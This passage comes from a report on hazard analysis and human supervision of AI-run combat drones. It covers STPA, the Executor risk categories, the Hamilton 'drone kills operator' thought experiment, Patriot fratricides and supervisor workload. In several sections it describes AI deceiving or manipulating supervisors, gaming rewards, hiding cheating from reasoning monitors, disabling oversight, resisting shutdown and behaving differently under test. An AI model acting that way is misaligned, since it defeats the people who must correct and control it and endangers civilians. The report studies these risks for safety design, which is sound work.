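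DeepSTPA also looks for causes inside each of the network's layers, the successive stages of calculation between image and answer. This part is harder to put into practice. Engineers know what a radio should do, but they can seldom state what one layer should produce, so they would struggle to recognise an unsafe output from it.

Some systems also change after they enter service. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, treat the part that makes the changes as a controller in its own right, and sort the changes into four types:

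| Type of change | What engineers can establish in advance | Possible example in a drone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It doesn't affect safety | Compressing maintenance logs differently |
| I | Every option is safe in all conditions | Switching between two approved radio channels |
| II | Each option is safe in certain conditions, which the system must check first | Using a faster recognition mode, but only in clear weather |
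| III | They can't list the options, or can't show that they are safe | Retraining the recognition network during a war |

An AGI that invented its own plans would be making type III changes, so the system would have to assess each option during operation. Analysts using STPA can require this check and ask how it might fail, but they can't carry it out in advance for a plan that doesn't exist yet.

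### Does a hierarchy suit advanced AI?

McLean, one of Salmon's co-authors on the Executor, has objected that hierarchical models may not suit advanced AI. For example, although the control structure for the radar mission places the supervisor above the drone, an AGI drone might understand the battle better than the supervisor, choose what the supervisor sees, and argue for a strike it had already decided on. The supervisor would still approve the strike, but the drone would in effect be giving the orders, the reverse of what the diagram shows.

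The best reply is that a control structure shows authority without assuming obedience. Leveson and Thomas state that a command in the diagram may not be followed, and that a major aim of STPA is to anticipate this. They also don't require a single chain of command, since controllers can share a level, bypass one another or control the same thing. Analysts who worry that an AGI will manipulate its supervisor can draw the manipulation as an arrow from the drone to the supervisor and apply the four categories to it. Even if they draw the drone's images only as feedback, the fourth step includes considering feedback that is accurate but misleading.

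This addresses the complaint about the diagram's shape, but an AGI could find routes that aren't in the diagram. It might persuade a maintainer to relax a setting, or get another drone to make a request that the AGI's own supervisor had refused. Kopeikin's method allows for changes in who is in charge, but analysts can only examine the changes they think of.

The XQ-58A team's partial solution was to assume that the software could issue any command and to examine the safeguards around it. This works as long as the software can't alter those safeguards or get past them by persuasion. A hardware timer meets this condition much better than a supervisor, whom the software might persuade.

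## Five kinds of risk in an AI combat drone

Salmon's team has published three papers about the Executor, its imagined AGI-run combat drone. The team presented the first, *It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it*, at the October 2022 annual meeting of HFES, the American human factors society, in Atlanta. That paper used only the broken nodes method. *Summoning the demon?* (Read, Salmon and colleagues, 2023) applied three methods, an approach the team calls "many model". Salmon and colleagues (2024) combined broken nodes with broken links.

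The 2022 and 2023 papers agree that the most critical risks concern an AGI's goals and intelligence rather than poor performance. This agreement adds less credibility than agreement between methods normally would, because the same eight researchers wrote all three papers and the MILTON study. If all eight held the same mistaken belief about AGI, it could have shaped every model they built.

### The categories

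The 2024 study sorts its findings into sub-optimal performance, goal alignment, super-intelligence, over-control and enfeeblement risks. Its abstract doesn't define these terms. Sub-optimal performance seems to mean ordinary failures to do the job well, since existing defence design processes can manage most of these risks, according to the study. Goal alignment and super-intelligence match the two critical risks in the earlier papers.

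The meanings of the other two terms are less certain. "Over-control" could mean that people restrict the drone too tightly, or that the drone controls too much. "Enfeeblement" usually means that people lose abilities they have handed over to machines. Gemma Read, one of the eight researchers, raised a similar concern in 2023 when she asked whether an AGI that made life comfortable would also take away people's opportunities to learn and improve.

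On these readings, the categories might look like this in the radar mission:

| Category | Likely meaning | Radar mission |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-optimal performance | The AGI does its job badly | The drone mistakes a weather radar for a military one |
| Goal alignment | The AGI pursues a goal at the expense of other values | The drone sends its requests when the supervisor is too busy to check them |
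| Super-intelligence | The AGI becomes too capable for people to manage | Nobody on the commander's staff can tell whether the drone's plan is sound |
| Over-control | People restrict the AGI too much, or it controls too much | The supervisor has to approve every turn, and the drone arrives too late |
| Enfeeblement | People lose the ability to manage without the AGI | After years of accepting the drone's identifications, supervisors can't recognise a radar themselves |

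The MILTON study mostly sorted risks by what they would damage, such as safety or efficiency. The Executor's five categories describe how things go wrong, which is more useful to a designer. A failure in any of them could kill civilians, and better image recognition would prevent only some of those deaths.

*The AI risk repository*, a database and classification of AI risks, similarly lists AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human ones separately from AI that has dangerous capabilities. It also notes that people may introduce the conflict themselves during design, for example by rewarding a system for something slightly different from what they want.

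### One missile, five explanations

A single event can belong in different categories depending on its cause. Suppose the drone's missile is on its way to the radar site when the supervisor orders the drone to divert it. The drone replies that the missile would fall on a village if diverted, and lets it continue.

If the drone refuses to divert because it has misread its map and there is no village, this is sub-optimal performance. If its map correctly shows no village but it refuses anyway to get credit for destroying the radar, this is a goal alignment problem. If the drone is right, but on the basis of a calculation that no person could check in time, its refusal saves lives, but the supervisor is no longer managing it. This is a super-intelligence risk. If supervisors could once have judged where a missile would land but have lost the skill, the problem is enfeeblement. Making the drone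 obey every order to divert would prevent all such refusals, but this would be over-control, because the missile would hit the village if there is one.

The log might look the same in the first four cases. To distinguish poor performance from a goal alignment problem, an analyst can ask what would happen if engineers made the drone better at everything. It would misread fewer maps, but the villages it invented would be more convincing. With super-intelligence, the improvement itself creates the risk.

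Goal alignment problems vary widely in seriousness. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) separates specification gaming, in which a system follows the letter of its instructions but not their purpose, from cases where a system's objective has diverged from the intended one and the system actively conceals this. A drone is gaming its specification if it picks easy targets because its score counts only the number destroyed. Reporting a nonexistent village to keep a supervisor from interfering is closer to concealment. Changing the score might correct the first drone, but the second might only appear corrected.

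Some dangers fit none of the categories well. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* points out that even if a weapon performs as intended, an adversary may not know whether its behaviour reflects a human decision. Suppose the drone circles near a border, as ordered, and the other side takes this for preparation to attack. The drone has performed well, pursued the right goal and stayed under control, and its supervisor has lost no skills. An analyst who used the five categories as a checklist could miss this risk.

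### Are two of the categories new?

Salmon and colleagues claim that conventional safety management has "not previously encountered or dealt with" goal alignment and super-intelligence risks. If that is right, an air force can't rely on its existing processes for them, and the study calls for new safeguards. The claim seems to need four premises:

1. Conventional safety management looks for departures from intended performance, such as broken parts, human errors and faulty software.
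2. A drone with a goal alignment problem can do harm without any such departure, by effectively pursuing the goal its designers gave it.
3. Conventional safeguards depend on people who understand a system well enough to overrule it, and a super-intelligent drone would exceed their understanding.
4. No earlier technology has put safety managers in either position.

The description of conventional practice is fair to failure modes tables but too narrow for the field as a whole. Safety engineers have long known that automation can work exactly as designed and still cause harm. The Navy software worked as designed when it replaced a dummy missile with a live one to get a good firing position, but this violated the far more important requirement that nobody fire a real missile at another Navy aircraft.

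A similar, well-known case occurred in civil aviation in 1993, when a Lufthansa Airbus landed at Warsaw on a wet runway in a crosswind. To prevent the thrust reversers from opening in flight, the software blocked them until both main landing gear legs were pressed down. One side touched down well before the other, so the reversers came on late. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and two people died. The software had not malfunctioned, but its rule against opening the reversers in flight increased the risk of an overrun.

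Military policy has also addressed harmful behaviour by autonomous weapons since at least 2012, when a Pentagon directive quoted in The Washington Times called for guidelines to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that "could lead to unintended engagements". Gaming a supervisor's approvals might count as such a failure, but only if officials read "failure" broadly enough to include the behaviour of a drone with no fault in its equipment or code.

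The goal alignment problem is old in its general form, but with an AGI it could appear in many more ways. After the Warsaw crash, engineers could find the rule that had delayed the reversers and predict its effect on the next landing. An AGI with the goal of getting a strike approved could show its supervisor a misleading image, ask at a busy moment or make a persuasive argument. If engineers forbade one of these, the AGI could still use the others, or a method they hadn't imagined.

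Existing methods can at least represent this problem. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) lists preliminary causes for a kill switch failing to work properly. One is that the AI ranks its goals differently from the system controlling it, and so follows only the commands that suit its own ranking. The analysis also includes an AI whose actions match its controllers' commands but result from its own decisions. Such a drone might abort 50 strikes when ordered to because it had already decided against each one. Its perfect record of obedience would give its supervisor no evidence about what it would do when it disagreed.

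The premise about understanding supports a stronger claim to novelty. People already rely on machines whose workings they can't follow. A pilot trusts the flight computer without checking its arithmetic because engineers have tested it. The pilot is assuming that the computer behaves the same way in service as in tests. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* warns that risk estimates would become even less reliable if models could detect tests and followed instructions only during them. Some current models show signs of recognising tests.

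Engineers can usually infer a low failure rate from a long run of successful trials. A drone that behaves well only when it detects a trial would undermine that inference, because even thousands of successes would reveal almost nothing about how it behaves in combat. Earlier weapons could not have invalidated their tests in this way.

The word "encountered" is therefore too strong for goal alignment, but "dealt with" is more defensible for both categories. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), most AI-specific risk management standards predate today's general-purpose systems, and their developers had narrow AI in mind. Air forces do have existing guidance to build on. An article in War on the Rocks notes that the US Air Force already publishes mission manuals, such as those for flight testing, that apply to many aircraft types. It proposes similar guidance for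 commanding AI agents, which would cover how to "supervise systems, not lead people".

### The drone that attacks its operator

The best-known story of a misaligned combat drone is the one Colonel Tucker Hamilton told in London in 2023. The drone's mission closely resembles the radar mission. According to the Royal Aeronautical Society's summary, quoted in Willison (2023), an AI drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human operator making the final decision on each attack. The drone had learned in training that destroying the sites was the preferred outcome. It treated the operator's refusals as interference with its mission and attacked the operator.

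Digby's Blog's *Air Force denies AI “killed” operators in simulation* quotes Colonel Hamilton as saying that the drone then lost points for killing the operator, so it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders. Some outlets reported this as a real simulation, and PC Gamer's *A US Air Force AI drone simulation ended with the drone going rogue* called it "not just a fable". The society later added to its summary that the story was a "thought experiment" intended to illustrate how such systems could go wrong.

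A thought experiment can still be right about incentives, and simple arithmetic can check this one. Suppose the drone finds ten sites and gets one point for each that it destroys. The operator would forbid three of the attacks. The drone's score then depends on whether it may fire unless the operator objects, or only after the operator approves:

| What the drone does | Score if it fires unless told not to | Score if it fires only after approval |
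|---|---|---|
| Obeys the operator | 7 | 7 |
| Kills the operator at the start | 10 | 0 |
| Kills the operator and loses 5 points for it | 5 | −5 |
| Destroys the communication tower | 10 | 0 |
| Persuades the operator to allow every attack | 10 | 10 |

The story makes sense only if the drone can treat silence as permission to attack. If its weapon stays locked until the operator approves an attack, the drone can't earn any more points after killing the operator or destroying the tower. Hamilton's version doesn't explain why the drone could keep attacking without an operator if the operator made the final decision. The rule for lost communications therefore affects the drone's incentives, as well as what happens when a radio breaks.

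Requiring approval doesn't solve the whole problem. In the last row, the drone earns ten points for persuasion under either rule, so a drone that can't gain by removing its operator can still gain by misleading them. This scenario is less dramatic, but it is probably more useful to analyse because it doesn't require a drone to attack its own side.

The arithmetic also supports Hamilton's point about penalties. With three forbidden attacks, any penalty above three points for killing the operator makes that a bad choice, but attacking the tower remains as attractive as before. Penalising harmful acts one at a time works only if the designers can list them all.

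The story can't show that a real drone would behave this way, or how often. Nobody trained the drone, so there is no learning process to examine. A drone that learned purely by trial and error in a simulator could discover the attack only if the simulator included an operator it could hit, and if hitting the operator stopped the refusals. An AGI might work out the same plan by reasoning, without trying it first. The story doesn't distinguish between these cases, although the difference largely determines which drones the story applies to.

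*Desired behaviors*, a critical account of AI alignment as a form of ethics, describes a wider habit of treating imagined failures as evidence. The more unexpectedly an imagined system subverts a harmless-looking goal, the more its audience takes the story to show that such systems are uncontrollable. But surprise is a poor measure of probability, because a storyteller can add a clever twist, like Hamilton's tower, to any design. Analysts using broken nodes face the same temptation to treat surprise as evidence when they imagine the possible effects of a failed value.

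### Disagreement among human factors researchers

In 2023, ten human factors researchers, six of them from the Executor team, independently answered the same questions about the risks of AGI and what their discipline should do about them. The researchers broadly agreed that the risks deserved attention but disagreed about what the risks were.

Nancy Cooke, who directs a centre on human, AI and robot teams at Arizona State University, argued that AGI is not possible. Cooke said that people and AI are intelligent in different ways, and that even a true AGI would carry the same kind of risk as guns or planes, which people can use for good or evil. Cooke prefers narrow systems that each do one thing reliably, just as one dog sniffs out drugs and another finds bombs.

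Cooke's view of what is possible looks much weaker now that a single AI model can do expert work in fields as different as mathematics and programming. The preference for narrow systems is still a reasonable design policy. Using separate software for navigation and recognition on a radar mission would give each program less scope to plan around the supervisor. But it wouldn't remove emergent risks, because the misunderstanding over the word "confirmed" could arise with only narrow software and a well-trained person.

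Cooke's comparison with guns is harder to accept because it places the danger in people's intentions. A commander who rewards a drone for disabling sites may intend no harm to civilians, but the drone may still harm them.

Cummings, a professor of robotics at George Mason University, was far more worried about people who thought AGI had already arrived or was only a few years away. Cummings's examples included Tesla drivers who climb into the back seat because the car seems able to drive itself. A commander might similarly assume that a drone with impressive but brittle software can handle any situation, and drop the checks it still needs.

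A study of the Executor is poorly suited to finding this risk, because it envisions a world in which the drone really is an AGI. Analysts would have to model a second drone that everybody mistakes for an AGI, and ask what its supervisor would stop checking. The forecast behind Cummings's concern has become much easier to dispute since 2023, but better AI may make overtrust worse, because people get fewer reminders to check a system that rarely fails.

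Baber co-authored the Executor but doubts that alignment can solve the risks of AGI. Attempts to align an AGI often assume that people can express their values as clear, consistent quantities for it to maximise. Baber thinks this assumption is mistaken, and that specifying values ever more precisely could start an arms race in which the AGI finds a way round each new definition. In the radar mission, someone would have to tell the drone how many disabled radar sites are worth one civilian life. A commander is unlikely to have such a number, and might reasonably judge two similar strikes differently.

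This is consistent with the finding that goal alignment is a critical risk, since a person can accept that finding and still doubt the proposed solution. But it is a reason to doubt any safeguard that consists mainly of a better scoring formula. Baber suggested that the values and priority measures in an abstraction hierarchy could help capture what matters in a particular field, and preferred to judge consequences in context.

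Stanton, another of the Executor's authors, wrote that AGI could have all the risks people have already experienced with automation, "only more so". This is hard to reconcile with the claim that two categories are new, unless a risk that differs enough in degree counts as a new kind. Stanton also thought the danger would depend on how intelligent an AGI was and how many systems it was connected to.

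Researchers in other fields have questioned whether AGI is the right thing to study. Enemark told a UK parliamentary committee that a single AGI controlling a complex combination of functions was "highly speculative" and therefore less relevant to its inquiry than AI that performs specific functions (*Written Evidence (AIW0004)*). *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) argues that autonomous weapons are a nearer danger than superintelligent AGI because they require fewer assumptions about how technology will develop. Both objections apply more to super-intelligence than to goal alignment. A system needs some freedom to choose its methods before it can pursue a goal in the wrong way, but it doesn't need to be an AGI.

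### AI agents that cheat

AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, already pursue goals in ways their users didn't intend. For example, researchers have found coding agents rigging the tests meant to check their work instead of writing a program that does the job. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* also lists more serious behaviour observed in frontier models, including copying themselves, acquiring resources beyond their intended scope and resisting shutdown.

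Behaviour like this makes the goal alignment risk much less speculative than it was when Salmon's team began studying the Executor. The behaviour is weaker evidence about super-intelligence, because people could still detect and study what these agents did.

Evidence from model training supports Hamilton's point about penalties better than the story does. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on coding tasks. The model learned to keep such plans out of its written reasoning but still cheated often. As with the operator and the tower, the penalty discouraged one behaviour without removing the reason for it.

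The attack on the tower also has a rough parallel in tests of AI models. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models a goal and let them discover that a monitoring system stood in its way. Some of the models disabled the monitoring. The researchers set up this conflict deliberately and strongly urged the models to pursue the goal, so the tests are good evidence that models can undermine oversight, but not of how often they would in ordinary use.

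None of this gives a failure rate for a combat drone's fault tree, because how often an agent cheats depends on which scenarios the testers choose, and a drone would face different tasks, probably with different software. The Royal Australian Air Force's *Beyond the Buzzwords* describes an autonomous aircraft as one that decides how to solve a problem instead of just following a rule, and it calls today's collaborative combat aircraft only semi-autonomous. An aircraft that turns a pilot's directive into manoeuvres has far fewer ways to cheat than an agent that can edit files, run programs and change settings.

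A drone also can't fake success as easily as a software agent can. An agent may be able to alter the test that measures its work, but a drone can't make a radar stop transmitting by editing a file. It could still send a misleading report. If the commander judges success by the drone's own images of the damage, the drone is effectively grading its own work, and an independent aircraft would have to check whether the radar is still working.

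A drone should be more cautious than a software agent needs to be, because an agent's users can often undo a mistake by restoring an earlier version, but nobody can undo the destruction of a building. Engineers train drone software in simulators, where it can make thousands of attempts and crash without consequences, but a shortcut it learns there could go unnoticed until the drone uses it on a real mission.

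## What is known about humans supervising drones

Many safeguards against a misbehaving drone depend on a supervisor noticing the problem in time. Nobody has supervised a drone run by AGI, but military crews have spent decades flying drones remotely and overseeing automated missile batteries. Researchers have also tested how many robots one person can handle. Analysts can check their predictions about supervisors against this experience and research.

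### Four explanations for one bad approval

Suppose the drone on the radar mission labels a weather radar as military and requests permission to strike it, and the supervisor approves. One possible reason is workload, the share of a person's mental capacity that a task takes up. An overloaded supervisor knows the image needs a closer look but has no time to take one.

Overtrust means believing that a system is more reliable than it is. An overtrusting supervisor has time to check the system but sees no need to. Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's answer more weight than the other evidence warrants. A supervisor with this bias notices that the radar is beside a civilian airport but accepts the drone's label anyway. Skill loss is the decline of an ability through lack of practice. It is probably part of what Salmon's team calls enfeeblement. A supervisor who has lost the skill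 studies the image carefully and still can't tell one kind of radar from the other.

These problems need different remedies. Spacing out the drone's requests would help an overloaded supervisor, but it would not help one who can no longer recognise a radar. Overtrust is a belief that is easy to confuse with automation bias, which shows up in decisions. A supervisor who says the drone is often wrong may still follow its label when that label is the first thing on the screen.

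Too little work can also cause mistakes. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) point out in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that performance tends to decline when workload is either too high or too low.

### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating most of a job can make the rest harder. The paper mainly concerns industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers who consider people unreliable automate everything they can, which leaves the operator with the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. The operator usually has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

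Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An expert who has spent years watching an automated plant may have become a beginner at running it. Yet the operator usually has to take over because something unusual has happened, which calls for more skill than normal. The operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the plant. People who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to build one. An operator who has to take over at once must act on very little information.

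Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't effectively monitor a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can alert them to problems, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't guarantee attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. A drone supervisor could similarly approve strikes without taking in the information about them.

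The most important problem in supervising a very capable drone is checking its decisions. If a computer decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, the person can't check in real time that it is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. If the designers used a computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it makes little sense to rely on that judgement to catch the computer's mistakes.

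Bainbridge also reported a concern that automated plants relied on skills their operators had learned by running plants by hand, which later generations would not have. The first airborne supervisors of Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs) will be F-22 pilots, who learned to fight without drones. Trials with these pilots may therefore make supervision look easier than it will be for people who train after drones have taken over much of the work.

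The paper is an argument based on earlier studies, not an experiment. Its half-hour limit probably applies better to a supervisor on the ground, waiting for a drone to find something, than to a fighter pilot in combat, who is more likely to have too much to watch.

### Two friendly aircraft shot down in 2003

The US Army's Patriot air defence system provides a real-world test of these ideas. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of experience with the system, explains how the automatic mode contributed to two disasters.

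Engineers had adapted that mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and misidentifying an aircraft is much easier. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews then used that mode against Iraqi ballistic missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Army came to trust it. Afterwards, the Army gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people.

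During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile system classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the Patriot's crew shot the aircraft down. The rules treated this as self-defence. Commanders apparently wanted a further check before any more shots, so units switched their launchers to standby. The system stayed in automatic mode but couldn't fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

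Radar interference then made a ballistic missile appear where there was none. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare for a shot. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. According to Hawley, the interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile and found a US Navy F-18 instead.

The officer understood "ready" to mean "prepare", but for a launcher in automatic mode it amounted to an order to fire. This is the same kind of emergent risk as the confusion over "confirmed" in the radar mission. It also shows how a safeguard can create a new hazard, because the standby rule turned a routine order into a command to shoot. An analyst using Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis could have found the problem by asking when an order to make launchers ready would be dangerous, but only if the control structure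 included both the standby rule and the automatic mode.

Hawley identifies overtrust as a major contributor to both shootdowns. The crews acted as they had been trained, and their training emphasised drills over critical thinking. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", whatever formal authority the crew has.

In 1992, Hawley wrote a paper warning of the problems that automation could cause in air defence. A senior technical specialist on the Army's investigation later said the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in the war. This is impressive evidence that human factors research can anticipate failures, but the account comes from Hawley, who made the predictions, and broad warnings are easier to match to later events than specific ones.

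Hawley claims that human factors specialists are very good at predicting which kinds of error will occur, but very poor at predicting when or how many. This supports using methods such as broken nodes and broken links to list possible failures without giving them probabilities. Hawley adds that specialists advise designers better once a prototype exists. The Executor has no prototype, so detailed advice on it calls for caution.

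### What drone mishaps add

Hawley counts the two shootdowns among 11 engagements, too few to establish a useful error rate. Mishap records for remotely piloted aircraft contain many more cases. Tvaryanas and Thompson (2008), in *Recurrent error pathways in HFACS data*, compiled a database of all 95 mishaps and safety incidents reported to the Air Force Safety Center in fiscal years 1997 to 2005 for the MQ-1 Predator, a predecessor of the Reaper.

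The researchers used the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which sorts causes into four levels: unsafe acts, the conditions that led to them, poor supervision and organisational influences. They wanted to see whether the same chains of causes recurred. For example, an organisation might cut training, a supervisor might then assign an unprepared crew, and that crew might misread a display. If a chain recurs, correcting an early link could prevent several kinds of crash.

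The Air Force's records for 2006 to 2011 include 88 Predator and Reaper mishaps related to human error. The lifetime rate for mishaps of all kinds was 7.58 per 100,000 flight hours for the Predator and 4.58 for the Reaper. But the human errors did not differ statistically significantly between the two aircraft when crews flew them from the same kind of ground control station. This suggests that the station affects human performance more than the aircraft does, although a sample of 88 could easily be too small to show a modest difference. If so, the controls in the F-22's cockpit deserve as much study as the CCA drones.

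Equipment still causes most of the US Army's drone mishaps, according to its *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety*. Mishap rates for the Army's Shadow and Gray Eagle drones rose in fiscal years 2019 to 2021, and mishaps related to human error increased significantly. The Army believes that rapidly expanding its drone fleet reduced safety. Because equipment is the main cause of mishaps, conventional hazard analysis can still identify many hazards, even as human error gets more attention.

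These records are much less informative about decisions to use force, because a database of aircraft mishaps may not include a strike on the wrong building if the aircraft lands safely.

### How many drones can one person direct?

Researchers call the number of drones that one person can control the fan-out. *FleetScape* (2026), which presents a mixed-reality control table for drone fleets, describes it as an estimate based on two times. Activity time is how long a drone can work usefully on one instruction, and interaction time is how long the person spends giving it. In its simplest form:

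fan-out = activity time ÷ interaction time

If a drone can work for two minutes on an instruction that takes 30 seconds to give, one person can direct four drones. A pilot who spends half their time flying a fighter can direct only two.

The formula works best when drones need attention one at a time. When several need it at once, requests can queue for dangerously long even if the average workload seems manageable. For example, if four drones find targets at the same moment and each request takes 30 seconds to assess, the fourth request waits 90 seconds before the supervisor looks at it.

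Estimates of how many robots one operator can control vary widely. *Should we get involved?*, a paper on teams of people and robots, cites a computer simulation of a surveillance mission in which one operator could effectively control up to three. The operators were also simulated, so the result depends on the modellers' assumptions about human limits.

Adams and colleagues concluded that one person can supervise a swarm of 100 robots. In a US military field exercise in November 2021, a single commander used a virtual reality headset to direct a swarm of ground robots and small drones, some real and some simulated. Software grouped the robots by task and could choose which ones to send. Wearable sensors and a workload model produced 12,181 usable estimates of the commander's workload, and only 3.2% of them indicated overload.

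The system made an estimate every five seconds, so these figures represent about 32 minutes of overload in 17 hours. That is a small share of the time, but it would be serious if it included the decisions to use force. The study tested only two commanders, both of whom had helped to develop the system. The robots also identified enemies and civilians by reading printed tags, which is far easier than telling a military radar from a civilian one. The study is good evidence that one person can send many robots to search buildings, but weak evidence about approving strikes.

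Losing or gaining drones during a mission can also affect a supervisor's workload and accuracy. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and participants had to report its colour and rate their workload. After the swarm shrank by two drones, participants tended to report higher workload than when it had been that size all along. Small increases tended to have the opposite effect. When the swarm changed by eight drones, these effects disappeared, but accuracy fell after increases and improved after decreases.

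A supervisor who has just lost two drones may therefore not feel the full relief of having fewer to watch. But the effects were modest, and the participants were online volunteers, not drone operators. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that software could do most of this monitoring, leaving people to assign tasks and deal with unfamiliar problems.

Aircraft may be harder to monitor than ground vehicles. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), 18 people watched for collisions around a simulated autonomous car and a simulated drone. They reported higher workload and lower situation awareness with the drone. But hazards could come from 14 positions around the drone and only 8 around the car, so the study can't separate the effect of flight from the effect of having more places to watch.

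The researchers also gave participants a vest that vibrated to show where a hazard was. Participants reported better awareness with the vest than with screens alone, and no increase in workload. Such a vest might help a pilot whose eyes are busy, but the awareness scores were self-ratings. Participants wearing the vest with every screen switched off rated their awareness higher than when they could see the surroundings. They may have felt well informed because the vest gave them the only information the task required, the hazard's location, whereas a strike decision also depends on what the target is and who is near it.

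### Does more autonomy lighten the load?

On 1 December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior US Air Force acquisition official, warned that connecting all the available sensors could "risk drowning people in the data". *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that he described operators as already overwhelmed by their mental workload and called for decisions about lethal force to become largely intuitive. The Air Force has not made clear how many CCAs it expects one person to manage, but past suggestions range from three to eight. *Air Force must build trust to add drone wingmen, report says* (Losey, 2022) reports that Heather Penney, a former fighter pilot at the Mitchell Institute, an air power think tank, argued in 2022 that designers must make sure drone wingmen don't overwhelm pilots.

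Other officials have been more optimistic. In January 2025, Major General Joseph Kunkel, the Air Force's director of force design, said that fairly simple autonomy had reduced pilots' workload enough for them to direct more drones than expected. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now CCAs Can Do Things ‘We Didn’t Think Were Possible’* also quotes the head of Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-35, as saying that an F-35 could already control eight drones. After a test in which two fighter pilots each controlled two XQ-58A drones, the Air Force Research Laboratory credited drone wingmen with reducing pilot workload.

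None of these statements came with workload measurements, and a manufacturer's claim that a fighter can control eight drones doesn't show that its pilot can supervise eight strikes. The two generals' accounts may be compatible, because Kunkel was talking about the effort of using the drones, while Cropsey was mainly concerned with the information they and other sensors will send back. Autonomy can leave a pilot with fewer instructions to give but more reports to understand.

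Checking a machine can take more effort than its help saves. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which computer assistance made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

Air forces may also use any time saved to add drones. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), for example, presents software that turns one typed sentence into a mission for up to five drones, which cuts the time needed to instruct each of them. Suppose that better navigation software lets a drone work for eight minutes instead of two on each 30-second instruction. By the formula, the fan-out rises from 4 to 16. If each drone requests one strike an hour, the supervisor would have 16 strikes an hour to judge instead of 4, and each would be no easier to judge than before.

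More autonomy therefore probably does relieve supervisors of steering and giving routine instructions. There is much weaker evidence that it relieves them of judging what a drone has found or taking over when it fails, and experience with Patriot suggests that those tasks can become harder. Still, constant control by crews isn't always best. Hawley supports a high level of automation against large salvos of ballistic missiles, when people who intervene too often could be overwhelmed.

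### Approving each strike against the clock

None of the people in these experiments had to approve or refuse real strikes against a deadline, so the implications for the radar mission are partly inference. Requiring approval has a clear advantage over Patriot's automatic mode, because the strike does not go ahead if the supervisor is too busy to respond. But when the supervisor does respond, how well the safeguard works depends on their judgement.

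An air force might find it hard to tell from its records whether that judgement is any good. Suppose a drone makes 1,000 requests, 20 of which are for the wrong target. Suppose also that a careful supervisor catches 15 of the errors and a hurried one catches 4, and that neither refuses a correct request:

| | Careful supervisor | Hurried supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Correct requests approved | 980 | 980 |
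| Wrong requests approved | 5 | 16 |
| Share of all requests approved | 98.5% | 99.6% |

The hurried supervisor permits more than three times as many wrongful strikes as the other, but their approval rates differ by only about one percentage point. With a more reliable drone, the approval rates would differ even less, and both supervisors would get less practice at spotting errors.

More time would help only if the supervisor could use it to gather evidence that the drone hadn't selected. Bainbridge's point about taking over also suggests that the supervisor should already be following the mission when the request arrives. A pilot who turns from a dogfight to an unfamiliar image can judge whether the request looks plausible, but has little basis for judging what it omits.

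Some of the time pressure is a design choice. A crew defending against a ballistic missile may have only seconds, but a drone that has found a radar site can often circle and wait. Waiting does give the enemy more time to shoot at the drone or at the aircraft behind it. Bainbridge argued that where a failure develops too fast for people to respond, the automatic response must be reliable, and that if this isn't possible and the cost of failure is unacceptable, the system should not be built.

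Researchers could test timed approval directly. *Eyes on the Mission* (2026) describes a simulator in which a commander protects a convoy with three semi-autonomous drones, coordinates air strikes on missile threats, and can help when a drone takes more than 30 seconds to identify a threat. Experimenters could add mistaken identifications to such a simulator, vary the time allowed for each decision, and count how many bad strikes experienced pilots refuse. Engineers could then use the measured error rate in their fault trees instead of guessing the effect of time pressure.

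## How the methods compare and how far they can be trusted

An air force assessing the drone in the radar mission could choose from several methods, and its choice would affect what it found. All of them ask analysts to imagine something going wrong, but they begin in different places:

| Method | What analysts fail | What they must know first | Example from the radar mission | What it tends to miss | Calculates likelihoods? |
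|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | Whatever could combine to cause one chosen outcome | The design, plus failure rates for any calculation | Jamming blocks both links, so an order to abort never arrives | Causes nobody thought to include | Yes |
| Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) | One part at a time | The list of parts | The camera sends an old image | Combinations of failures; harm in which no part breaks | Not by itself, though analysts often add estimates |
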